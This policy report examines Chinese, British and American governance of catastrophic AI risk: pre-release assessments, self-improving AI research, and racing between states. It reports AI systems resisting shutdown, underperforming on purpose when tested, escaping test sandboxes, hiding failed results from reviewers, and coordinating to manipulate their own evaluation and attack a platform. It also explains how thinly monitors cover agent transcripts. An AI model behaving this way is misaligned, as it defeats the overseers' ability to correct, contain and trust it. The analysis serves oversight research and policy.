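The remedies also became more specific. Sheehan and Singer list human control at critical stages, "circuit breakers" and a "one-click control" for extreme situations. Another remedy is regular testing for signs that a model could get out of control. According to the official English version, developers "will be required" to run these tests. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, prints the Chinese and English together, and the Chinese sentence says only that developers test regularly. The framework isn't law, so neither sentence creates a duty, but foreigners who read only the English could easily think it does.

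The second version also uses "loss of control" for misuse. Under the heading of loss of control over weapons knowledge, it describes extremists and terrorists using AI to learn how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Here people lose control of the knowledge, while the AI system does exactly what its user asks. Tsinghua CISS found no established definition of AI loss of control in Chinese writing and proposed one that covers both a system departing from its intended goals and people losing the ability to supervise it effectively. Because the phrase can also mean misuse, counting how often it appears in Chinese documents will overestimate how much attention officials pay to AI that acts against human wishes.

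The second version of the framework grades risk on five levels, from low to extremely serious, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. The level depends on how intelligent the system is, where people use it and how many use it. Counting users makes sense for false information, which does more harm the further it spreads. It works less well for loss of control, because a very capable model that ten researchers use in a laboratory could be more dangerous than a simple chatbot with 100 million users. To grade such a model correctly, a regulator would have to give intelligence much more weight than scale, and the framework leaves such decisions to the authorities for each sector.

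None of this is binding. DataGuidance's *China*, an overview for lawyers, describes the first version of the framework as neither a law nor a national standard. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) reports that Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, said regulators may still use the third version, published in September 2026, as a benchmark when they supervise companies.

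### What a developer must do before release

The main binding rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the CAC and six other agencies issued in July 2023. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider whose service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities" must carry out a security assessment and file with the regulator. In practice, this requirement covers most public chatbots, and several hundred services had completed the process by the end of 2025.

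TC260 set out the details of the assessment in a technical document in February 2024, most of which later became a national standard. A developer goes through roughly these steps:

1. Check the training data. The developer samples each source and rejects it if more than 5 per cent of the material is illegal or harmful. It then checks at least 4,000 items by hand, and 96 per cent of them must pass.
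2. Prepare filters and questions. The developer needs at least 10,000 banned keywords, 2,000 general test questions, 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer.
3. Test the model. At least 90 per cent of its answers to 1,000 or more test questions must be acceptable. It must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 per cent of the questions it should answer.
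4. File the results. The developer sends its assessment, keywords and test questions to the provincial office of the CAC. Officials there can test the model themselves before they pass the file to the national office.
5. Release the service and keep watching it. If the model produces illegal content, the provider must stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities.

The assessment covers 31 risks in five groups. The first group is content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state or divide the country. The other four are discrimination, commercial violations such as stealing trade secrets, infringement of people's rights, and answers too unreliable for uses such as medicine. In the same document, TC260 told developers to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for AI that could help with malware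 or with biological or chemical weapons. But it set no test questions or pass marks for these dangers.

| Danger | In TC260's frameworks | In the assessment before release |
|---|---|---|
| Banned political content | Yes | Detailed tests |
| Discrimination | Yes | Detailed tests |
| Unreliable answers | Yes | Tests for certain services |
| Help with biological or chemical weapons | Yes | A general caution |
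| AI that escapes human control | Yes | A general caution |

The pass marks also show that the drafters had banned content in mind rather than loss of control. A model can give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions and still pass. That may be tolerable for banned content, since one bad answer does limited harm and the provider can fix the model afterwards, but it would not be tolerable for escape attempts. An agent that carries out 1,000 tasks a day and tries to break out of its environment in even 1 per cent of them would make about ten attempts daily.

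The measures also exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public. A company can therefore train a powerful model and use it for its own research without filing. The EU's exemption for testing may leave a similar gap.

Two other sets of rules apply to AI directly. Since September 2025, providers have had to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video with both a noticeable label and a hidden one in the file's metadata. The labels help people recognise fake videos but don't affect what a model can do. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, has a new article on AI that provides for state support for research, data and computing power, as well as better ethical rules and closer monitoring of risks. The article is addressed mainly to the government and doesn't require developers to test for anything specific.

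China's more general rule on cybersecurity incidents may be more useful if a model actually escapes. Since November 2025, it has required companies to report serious incidents on their networks within hours. In the hypothetical case of a model that breaks into a freight company, the company would probably have to report the attack quickly, whoever or whatever was behind it. California's law might never require the developer to report it as an incident. But the Chinese rule depends on the victim noticing the attack, and it would not reveal an escape that damaged nobody's network.

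### An older system for controlling content

The order of events is strong evidence that these rules were not motivated by a fear of uncontrolled AI. The phrase about public opinion and social mobilisation comes from 2018 rules on security assessments for online services. China began requiring companies to register their recommendation algorithms in 2022 and to label some synthetic media in January 2023. The generative AI measures combined these tools later that year, and TC260 did not publish its scenario of AI seizing control until 2024.

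The 2025 labelling rules are the best example of a recommendation in the first framework that became binding, but TC260 had proposed them to help users judge where information comes from. Sheehan and Singer conclude that China has adopted binding AI rules mainly to control politically sensitive content, and secondarily because of concerns about privacy, discrimination and jobs. Chinese officials would have had reasons to adopt every one of these rules even if they had never heard of loss of control.

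Enforcement has followed the same priorities. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports that the labelling requirements and new rules for particular sectors drove an increase in enforcement this year. The CAC penalised the apps Jianying and Jimeng AI for labelling violations, according to Mills's *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (2026).

Compliance Week's *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built* argues, however, that China already has the means to control the release of a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos. This is a good point about legal powers. American officials had to use export controls to get Fable 5 and Mythos 5 withdrawn, while Chinese officials already review public chatbots before release and could add tests for hacking or resistance to shutdown.

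But so far they would be reviewing the wrong evidence. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. The standard Chinese assessment probably would not have revealed this ability, because it is a list of questions and answers and does not put the model in a restricted environment.

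### What changed in 2026

The most specific new measures concern AI agents. In May the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines that list "operational loss of control" among the security risks of agents. According to The Straits Times, developers are to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. These measures are close to what one would expect from a government worried about loss of control, but the guidelines are officially "implementation opinions", which Chinese agencies normally use to set a direction rather than to create penalties.

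TC260 published the third version of its framework on 14 September, again under the guidance of the CAC, according to *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), a notice from the state news agency Xinhua. The main change is in the treatment of uncontrolled behaviour, which the 2024 version listed last among ethical problems, as a remote possibility. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) now also classes it as a present fault of the models themselves, alongside hallucinations. It cites reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, deliberately underperformed when they recognised a test, or broke out of isolation into real systems. It also warns about AI that improves itself and calls for work on shared international principles for catastrophic risks.

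Higher-level documents are less specific. In its proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan, the Communist Party's Central Committee called for the use of AI throughout the economy and for better laws, standards and ethical rules to govern it. The proposals do not mention any catastrophic pathway. Xi came closer in July, when he told a conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control", but he did not describe what would happen if it did not.

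China still has no law specifically for frontier models. A Foreign Ministry official told a UN meeting in August that the government was speeding up its research into broader AI legislation. In November, *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), by the news aggregator AiSeek, summarised reports by Bloomberg and others that China was planning a set of standards, partly in response to the danger that AI could escape human control. Standards that apply during development could close the gap for models that a company uses only internally. The reports gave no timetable. Another state project, a safety benchmark for large models, addresses more ordinary problems such as data leaks and hallucinations, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026).

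China's state security bodies write mostly about human enemies. In July 2025 the Ministry of State Security warned that malicious users could turn AI into a "hidden weapon" (Global Times, *China's state security ministry warns AI could become 'hidden weapon' if misused*, 2025). In April 2026 the minister, Chen Yixin, listed six categories of threat to China, including the technology contest between great powers (Trivium China, *China's spy chief lays out threat landscape*, 2026). He singled out military AI as part of this contest (MLex, *China intelligence chief flags AI warfare as key front in tech rivalry*, 2026). In September he warned that American models such as Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure. In response he proposed stronger AI security, which would protect against an American hacker but not necessarily against a Chinese model that did not follow its developers'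 instructions.

He published that last warning while Anthropic's researchers were saying that AI could escape control and even cause human extinction. Chinese state sources did not respond with a single position. Global Times, a state newspaper, attacked Anthropic's call to slow AI development as a "Cold War" tactic. In the same month, TC260 published its examples of models resisting shutdown. A government can believe that the danger is real and still suspect an American company of using it to hold back Chinese competitors.

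### How seriously to take the warnings

Some observers read the frameworks mainly as diplomacy, and the documents themselves contain good evidence for this. The first was written to implement Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, and the first two came with official English translations. TC260 also lists foreign export restrictions on chips and software among the safety risks of AI, treating a trade dispute with the United States as a safety problem. Chinese diplomats can cite such a document when promoting the country's Global AI Governance Action Plan or negotiating with Washington. Meanwhile, Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* observed in 2025 that the CAC had not rushed to issue new binding law after its rules on generative AI.

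Those who think the concern is sincere point to the frameworks' Chinese audience. The CAC presents them at its annual domestic cybersecurity week, and TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal grading standard ten days after the second version was released. Sheehan and Singer conclude that the second framework was mainly a guide for Chinese officials, standards bodies and companies. They also note that a system outside human control would be outside the Party's control, which the Party has obvious reasons to fear. The 2021 ethical norms are further evidence, because they called for human control two years before Xi took the idea abroad. Chinese and American experts have continued to discuss loss of control in unofficial talks, according to Tsinghua CISS.

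It seems more likely that the drafters believe their warnings. It would be odd to write detailed guidance for Chinese agent developers, or to keep updating it as models misbehave in new ways, only to impress foreigners. The lack of binding rules does not prove insincerity, since the US government has also left most of this danger to voluntary measures. But there is much less evidence that Chinese law is following the warnings. So far, the recommendations that have become binding are mainly those that suited the existing system of content control. Sheehan and Singer wrote in 2025 that China weighed development more heavily than risk in both rhetoric and practice, and little in the binding rules has changed since then. A rule requiring companies to test models for escape or resistance to shutdown, including models they do not release, would be the first clear sign that the law is catching up.

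## AI systems that improve themselves

Developers can use a model for their own research without ever releasing it, so laws that take effect at release miss much of the danger of self-improvement. For years, officials hardly wrote about this danger. But on 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that the world was at a "tipping point", partly because AI might soon build its own successors.

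### Brief mentions, 2016 to 2026

*Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2016 by a White House committee under President Obama, already described how a sufficiently intelligent system might design a better one, which would design a better one still, until machines were far more intelligent than people. The committee gave human extinction as the worst outcome, but concluded that such long-term concerns "should have little impact on current policy".

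The committee reasoned that the government should do almost exactly the same things whether or not the fear was justified. It should deal with the safety, security and privacy problems of existing AI and fund research on the more distant ones. The committee also wanted officials to watch for milestones in AI and report them to senior members of the administration. Its reasoning was about right in 2016, when there was no automated AI research to regulate. But the argument holds only as long as every useful measure is worth taking even if the fear is unjustified, and a limit on automated research would be hard to justify without some fear of the self-improvement loop.

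Few official texts mentioned the pathway over the next decade, and they asked for little:

- The EU AI Act of 2024 mentions models "training other models" in recital 110, which creates no duties.
- President Biden's National Security Memorandum on AI, from October 2024, asked the American AI Safety Institute to test whether models could automate the development of other dangerous models. Companies took part voluntarily.
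- The US defence act of December 2025 ordered the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee by April 2026. Its task is to study the route to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work, and to propose how the military should adopt and govern it. This is a wider subject than self-improvement, and the act puts no duty on AI companies.

Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* cites the first two as evidence that AI building AI is a key official concern. This seems to overstate the AI Act's emphasis on the idea, which appears there only as three words in a list.

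British ministers were no more specific. In January 2026 the government said that its AI Security Institute would help identify emerging risks, including "pathways towards any kind of superintelligence", according to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*. Westminster Brief also reports that a month later a minister told the House of Lords that the Institute tested models against "clear red lines". The minister gave self-replication and deception as examples, but not self-improvement.

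### The Institute's letter

The Institute's directors wrote to Burnham on 29 November, and he published their four-page letter the next day. De Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, warned him that AI companies were already using AI to build their next models. The Institute published a longer explanation alongside it, AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, which describes the loop roughly as follows:

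1. AI agents write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose and test ideas, though people still set the priorities and judge the results.
2. This work helps to produce a more capable model.
3. The new model can do a larger share of the research on its successor.
4. In principle, AI ends up doing all of the work. The Institute uses "recursive self-improvement" for this last stage, at which no human intervention is needed.

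The Institute worries mainly that models could gain dangerous skills in hacking or biology sooner, and too quickly for anyone to measure the skills, assess the risks and test safeguards. It adds that each generation has more influence on the next as AI takes over more of the work. A model with a hidden fault might therefore pass it on to a successor that is harder to examine.

The letter is vague about the harm. De Zoete and Burnikell thought that AI's abilities might outgrow people's capacity to supervise it, and described the result only as "potentially significant consequences for harm". The primer is clearer because it mentions cyberattacks and biological misuse. It also shows why self-improvement is an awkward pathway to legislate for. Self-improvement causes harm by making misuse or loss of control more likely, so a government can respond to either of those without addressing self-improvement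 itself.

Burnham sounded more certain than his advisers. The transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, shows that he read out a passage from the letter saying that how far automation will go is "highly uncertain", then added in his own words that the prospect of recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) wrongly attributes those added words to the Institute.

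### How much research AI does

The letter's most striking figures come from the companies. The fullest list is in ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a post on a German blog, and Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, gives some of the same numbers and one more:

- At OpenAI, the average researcher directs nearly six eight-hour days of agent work for each day of their own. At the start of the year it was half a day. The agents complete almost half of these research tasks, which take several hours each, without human help.
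- OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, not counting shares.
- At Anthropic, AI led 26 per cent of research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People only supervised this work.
- METR, the non-profit that tests AI models, used internal company data to estimate that models are now improving about twice as fast because of AI's contribution.

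OpenAI has also rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for self-improvement, the first of its models to get that rating. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, "High" meant a model was as useful to each researcher as a strong mid-career engineer working as an assistant.

The first number measures how much work people delegate. A researcher who directs 48 hours of agent work in an eight-hour day has at most ten minutes to check each hour of it. The second measures what the agents' work is worth at some price, but agents can spend a lot on experiments that fail.

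Anthropic's 26 per cent measures how much of the work AI leads, not how much faster the work gets done. If AI did that 26 per cent instantly and everything else took as long as before, a year of research would take about nine months, a speed-up of roughly 1.35 times. To reach METR's doubling, AI would also have to speed up the human-led work, or lead a larger share of the work than it did at Anthropic in August. Both are plausible, since researchers use AI for work they lead themselves.

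METR's estimate is the most relevant because it concerns the speed of progress rather than the amount of activity. But it doesn't show whether progress will keep accelerating, because a company could double its speed once by giving every researcher good agents and then stay at the new speed.

### Will the loop run away?

Whether progress speeds up as AI takes over AI research depends on whether the research gets harder faster than AI gets better at it. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) expresses this as a number, *r*, which is how many times the performance of AI software doubles each time the total research effort to date doubles.

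Suppose that AI does all the research and the number of chips stays the same. Better software then means proportionally more research effort, and each doubling of performance takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. Starting with a doubling that takes 12 months:

| Value of *r* | Second doubling | Third doubling | Fourth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |
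| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 0.5 | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |

With *r* at 2, the series adds up to about 41 months, by which time the model predicts infinite performance. Infinite performance is impossible, so something would have to slow progress before then, but a lot could change first. With *r* at 0.5, progress becomes very slow even though AI does all of its own research, so full automation is not enough for an explosion.

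Eth and Davidson think a runaway loop is possible, but they discuss two things that could hold it back. First, researchers may need much more computing power to find better methods, because they learn from experiments and experiments need chips. If a company had a million brilliant agents but a fixed number of chips, agents would have to wait to run their experiments. Second, even a perfect design for a new model may need weeks or months of training before anyone can use it. The Institute's primer also says that progress could slow down as well as speed up.

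Outside experts are divided. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, accepts that coding assistants are transforming AI research and expects a year or more of rapid progress, but argues that this won't lead to a fast takeoff. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, also makes a sceptical case. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* (2026) came out of a July 2025 workshop where experts disagreed about how far automation could go, and identifies evidence that could help settle the question.

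One trend in the letter does show acceleration. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the length of the cyber tasks AI can complete alone had been doubling every eight months, and that by February 2026 the doubling time was under five months. At the newer rate, tasks get more than 5 times longer in a year, instead of 2.8 times. The strongest models since then have improved even faster. But companies have also been spending far more on chips, so the trend can't show how much of the acceleration came from AI doing research.

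There is good evidence that AI speeds up AI research at some companies, but only weak evidence on whether each round will be faster than the last. The government had a reason to act either way, because even a single doubling of speed halves the time that safety teams have to test each advance, unless their own work gets faster too.

### The limits of present safety methods

De Zoete and Burnikell told Burnham that there are "no known methods" for making sure a model consistently does what its developers intend. They also found no reliable evidence that current techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. The Institute's own tests of GPT-6.2 Astra provide some of the evidence for this. Faisal reports that the model hid failed results from reviewers and suspected in 85 per cent of runs that it was being tested. According to ai-monitor, the testers had tried to disguise the tests.

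Test results are harder to trust when a model identifies a situation as a possible test, although this doesn't necessarily change its behaviour. There are too many agents for people to watch them at work instead. About 30,000 run at once on Anthropic's internal platform. An automated monitor flagged about 100,000 of their transcripts, and people looked at about 50 of those, or one in 2,000. If 1 per cent of the flagged transcripts showed something serious, reviewers who chose 50 at random would more likely than not see none of the 1,000 serious cases. Reviewers presumably look at the worst cases first, but they can do this only if an AI system ranks the cases correctly.

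When the Institute used GPT-6.2 Astra to check another model's behaviour, it missed 19 per cent of the known violations. It missed 51 per cent when it could also read the other model's written reasoning, which one would expect to help. Perhaps the justifications in that reasoning misled it. These results are discouraging because monitoring models' reasoning is among the main safeguards that researchers propose against loss of control. New models also solve increasingly complex tasks without writing down intermediate steps, so there may be less reasoning to monitor in future.

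The letter also describes the July attack on Hugging Face. Around 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another coordinated for five days to manipulate their own evaluation, and about 700 of them went on to attack the platform. OpenAI found out when Hugging Face reported the break-in. A company that automates its research will depend on the same kind of isolation and monitoring, although these agents were not building a successor.

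Some companies may not be using the safeguards they have. In *We can't trust them completely*, Gioino (2026) reports that Alan Chan and Sam Manning said that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed". Chan and Manning wrote a paper on an intelligence explosion with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. This problem would be easier to fix than the others because it doesn't require a new discovery.

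### The response of 30 November

Burnham announced his response on the day he published the letter. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out the measures, which are listed below with what each does about self-improvement.

| Measure | Status | What it does about self-improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Four guardrails | Proposals to other governments | Could reveal automated research, if they apply to unreleased models |
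| Manchester Compact | Britain hopes for agreement at the G20 summit in November 2027 | Depends on a text that does not exist yet |
| AI Cabinet Committee | New, with Burnham as chair | Coordinates ministers; gives no power over companies |
| International standards | The Institute will publish details before the G20 meets in Miami on 14 December | Could define what companies should measure and report |
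| £500 million | In the Budget, on top of an earlier £200 million | Pays for some testing of frontier models, along with cyber defence |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Will be binding once Parliament passes it | Nothing directly |

The guardrails are control, transparency, independent verification and "AI for good". Control means that AI does what people want, and that people can tell when it goes wrong and step in. A company could hand over all of its research to AI and still claim to meet this guardrail, as long as it could stop the process. The claim might be hard to believe, since the Institute doubts that anyone can reliably supervise such a process, but the guardrail doesn't rule out the attempt.

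Transparency and verification are more promising. Burnham told the committee that independent experts could be "potentially embedded within the AI labs". Experts inside a company could see how much research AI does, who checks it and which safeguards are switched off, and would learn much more than an evaluator who receives a finished model shortly before release. But the press release doesn't mention embedding, and for now the government is only asking companies to be open and offering them the Institute's help.

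At the same hearing, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, said that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that some people in the labs were worried themselves and wanted governments to intervene. A company can sincerely want industry-wide rules and still withhold information about itself.

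The compact has the widest ambitions and the slowest timetable. If METR is right that progress has doubled in speed, the year before the summit will bring roughly as much progress as two years used to. Burnham acknowledged that the world couldn't wait until then. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) points out that the compact also needs American and Chinese support. President Trump posted in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The Institute's American counterpart gets about $10 million a year, an eighth of the Institute's budget.

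The only legislation in the package is a bill on cyberattacks. It tightens security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extends them to data centres and companies that manage IT for others. Organisations would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours or risk larger fines. A hospital would have to report an AI research agent that escaped and shut down its computers, but the bill would require nothing if the same agent designed a far more capable successor without harming anyone.

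The bill can't be a response to the letter, because ministers introduced it in November 2025. The money was already in the Budget. The speech covered cybersecurity because of an attack days earlier on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits. Burnham said AI tools had enabled the attack, and that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He also ordered a review of every department's defences and promised a National Cyber Action Plan for 9 December.

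There is a reasonable defence of this emphasis. One of the dangers in the Institute's primer is that self-improvement will bring powerful hacking tools sooner, and a country with better cyber defences will suffer less from them. Britain can make its hospitals harder to attack without anyone else's agreement, whereas it has much less influence over research in California. But better cyber defences address only one consequence of self-improvement. They would do nothing about biological weapons, or about a system that its developer could no longer stop.

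### Measures aimed at the loop itself

More direct proposals come from outside the government. Twelve days before the speech, Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which identifies ten gaps in British AI policy. Several concern what happens inside companies. The report found that Britain has no adequate controls on how developers train models or use them internally before release, no duty to report incidents, and no power to restrict or halt deployment. The MPs also note that the Institute is not a regulator and that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee it access to new models.

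Filling these gaps would give a government most of what it needs to deal with self-improvement. Officials would learn about automated research while it was happening, and could stop the use of a dangerous model. The obvious obstacle is that American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models. Britain could still apply such rules to Google DeepMind's large research staff in London, though the company might then move some of the work abroad.

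Reporting is the easiest measure to adopt. OpenAI and Anthropic already calculate figures on automated research, so requiring them to send these to the Institute every few months would add little work. The primer discusses what evidence would help governments track this automation. The figures would be useful only if every company calculated them the same way. OpenAI currently counts hours of agent work, while Anthropic counts the share of work that AI leads, so nobody can tell from the two figures which company has automated more.

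Limits are harder, and the main proposals for them come from the companies. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for legislation and the steps Anthropic has taken on its own. The Straits Times describes Amodei's plan as a "speed limit" on AI improving itself. One simple limit would be a two-week wait before a company could use each new model to develop its successor. A fixed delay like this has more effect as the loop speeds up, which is when it is most needed. It would add about 8 per cent to a six-month development cycle and almost half to a one-month cycle.

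If the wait were voluntary, a competitor that ignored it would gain two weeks each time. This is one reason companies have called for a shared slowdown. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI instead promised to halt development if a model could fully automate AI research before the company had adequate safeguards. This commitment does not slow development until a model reaches that threshold, but OpenAI decides when that has happened.

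Any law on automated research would have to define it. A ban on research with "no human involvement" would be easy to get around, because a company could pay someone to approve each experiment with a click. A rule on the share of work that AI leads would require officials to judge who led a project in which a person suggested the idea and 40 agents did the rest. Regulating how people check the AI's work may be more practical. A law could, for example, require people to review a minimum share of the transcripts that a monitor flags, or forbid companies from running more agents than they can supervise. At one transcript in 2,000, Anthropic would have to hire many more reviewers or run far fewer agents.

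## Racing between companies and between states

A two-week pause does a company little harm unless a competitor keeps working through it, and governments worry about each other in the same way. Officials describe the danger of this competition in two opposing ways. One is that the race itself is dangerous because each side cuts back on safety for fear of losing, which supports agreements to slow down. The other is that a rival could win, so too much caution could itself lead to disaster. Officials who take this view favor moving fast and holding the rival back.

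### The same game with one number changed

Suppose countries A and B are each developing a very capable AI system. Each can restrain itself by finishing its safety tests, or race by skipping them. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for each country, with A's number first.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 6, 6 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A country that races alone gets its system first, but the untested system may fail, so the outcome is worth only 4. If both race, failure is more likely and neither gains a lead. A country that restrains itself while the other races gets nothing.

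The two countries do best if both show restraint. But if A expects B to race, A should race too, because racing then gives A 1 and restraint gives it 0. If A thinks B will race with probability *p*, restraint is worth 6(1 − *p*) to A and racing is worth 4(1 − *p*) + *p*, so A should race only if *p* is above two-thirds. At a 20 per cent chance, for example, restraint is worth 4.8 and racing 3.4. In this scenario mistrust causes the race, and an agreement with inspections could prevent it.

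Suppose A's officials decide that B would use its lead to dominate them militarily. They now value losing at −20 instead of 0 and keep every other value the same. Restraint is then worth 6(1 − *p*) − 20*p*, and A should race once *p* passes 2/23, or about 9 per cent. At the same 20 per cent chance, restraint is worth 0.8, while racing is still worth 3.4.

A's officials are as worried about accidents as before, but their fear of losing has grown, which makes restraint much harder to arrange. In the first version, a penalty for racing of slightly more than 1 would make restraint A's best choice whatever B did. In the second, the penalty would have to exceed 21.

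A's best choice also depends on the payoffs. If winning alone were worth 8, A would race even if it were certain that B would hold back. If a race between both countries probably meant human extinction, worth −100 to each, A should hold back even if it were certain that B would race. People who disagree about racing therefore often disagree about how likely a rushed system is to cause a catastrophe and how bad a rival's victory would be.

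### American plans to win

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, created by Congress in 2018 and chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, wrote at length about the race between states. Its *Final Report* (2021) warned that China could overtake the United States as the world leader in AI within a decade. The commission wanted non-defence spending on AI research to reach $32 billion a year by 2026 and the armed forces to be ready to use AI widely by 2025. It also recommended staying at least two generations ahead of China in chipmaking, partly by working with the Netherlands and Japan to restrict exports of the machines that make advanced chips.

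The commission also saw dangers in a military race, warning that unchecked use of autonomous weapons could escalate a conflict by accident. It proposed that the United States, Russia and China each promise to let only humans authorise a nuclear strike. But it opposed a treaty banning autonomous weapons, because it doubted that anyone could verify compliance or that Russia and China would keep to the treaty.

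President Trump's plan of July 2025 has the story in its title, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. Its opening lines, which Asia Times quotes, describe "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and it lists more than 90 federal actions. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces the main text, in which most of the actions fall into four groups:

- Fewer rules. Agencies are to find and revise or repeal regulations that unnecessarily hinder AI, and to consider a state's AI laws when they decide where to spend discretionary AI funding. They are also to review Federal Trade Commission investigations begun under President Biden.
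- More computing power. The government is to speed up environmental permits for data centres, offer federal land for them, and expand the electricity grid.
- Exports to allies. American companies are to sell complete packages of chips, models and software to friendly countries, so that those countries do not buy from China.
- Denial to rivals. The Commerce Department is to explore ways of checking where advanced chips are, and to control parts of chipmaking machines that existing rules miss.

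One would expect these measures from a government that sees the race as a contest to win. The plan nowhere treats the race as a reason for caution. It also gives a competitive reason for calling for research into how models work and how to control them, which is that the armed forces cannot make full use of systems they cannot predict.

The plan does warn of misuse, though, saying that AI may help people carry out cyberattacks or develop chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It tells CAISI, the government's testing centre, to evaluate frontier models "in partnership with" their developers, but gives it no power to stop a release. Even here the plan cites the race as a reason, because it expects the dangers in American models to show what adversaries will soon possess.

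The passage on biosecurity is stricter. It says AI could help malicious actors make pathogens, and it would require every institution with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders and customers. It also calls for enforcement instead of "voluntary attestation", and the DNA policy of November 2026 partly provides that enforcement.

Reactions to the White House's AI Action Plan depended on which part people read. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, welcomed the section on evaluations but noted that the plan's value would depend on how agencies carried it out. Axios' *White House releases AI action plan* (2025) concluded that the plan let the industry move as fast as it wanted in the name of global competition. Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) observed that the emphasis on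 speed was bound to help companies lobby against regulation.

The plan fits the prediction well, since it discusses a race where it proposes faster AI development and misuse where it proposes screening and tests. But Trump had revoked Biden's order on AI six months earlier, and his party has favoured lighter regulation for decades, so he might have removed many of the same rules even if China had no AI industry. The export controls are better evidence for the prediction, because they make little sense without a rival.

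### Chinese and United Nations texts

China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan at a conference in Shanghai, three days after the American plan. Its 13 points cover subjects such as computing infrastructure, data, energy use, technical standards and help for developing countries. On safety, it calls for risk assessments, graded risk management and information sharing about threats. Premier Li Qiang also proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation.

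The plan does not name racing as a pathway, or explain how competition could lead developers to skip tests and what harm would follow. Li's complaint about competition was that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. That is a worry about being left out, which is understandable because Li's country cannot freely buy the best chips.

An earlier Chinese position paper on military AI, from 2021, more directly describes racing as a cause of harm, but only racing between armed forces. It asks major powers not to seek "absolute military advantage" and warns of miscalculation and escalating conflict.

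The UN's general texts on AI mostly call for cooperation without describing what would happen if countries competed. The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI without a vote in March 2024. The United States proposed it and China co-sponsored it, which would have been much harder if the text had criticized their rivalry. In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, governments agreed to set up a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI. Neither text names racing as a cause of catastrophe. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), by an expert advisory body to the UN Secretary-General, warns of races to the bottom on safety and rights, but it represents the views of that body's members, not those of governments.

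The clearest official UN text on racing is Resolution 78/241 of December 2023, on autonomous weapons, which 152 states voted for. It expresses concern about "an emerging arms race" and a lower threshold for conflict. The resolution presents both as effects of the weapons and does not say that the arms race would make conflict more likely, so it takes a generous reading to count it as describing racing as a pathway to catastrophe. Its main measure was to ask the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and write a report.

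Only sources outside government state the first story in full. One is *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), which compares four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt, and their ratings of these responses reflect its view that loss of control is the default outcome.

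| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries build the means to halt AI, then halt it | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| The US government races to control AI worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Companies compete under light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
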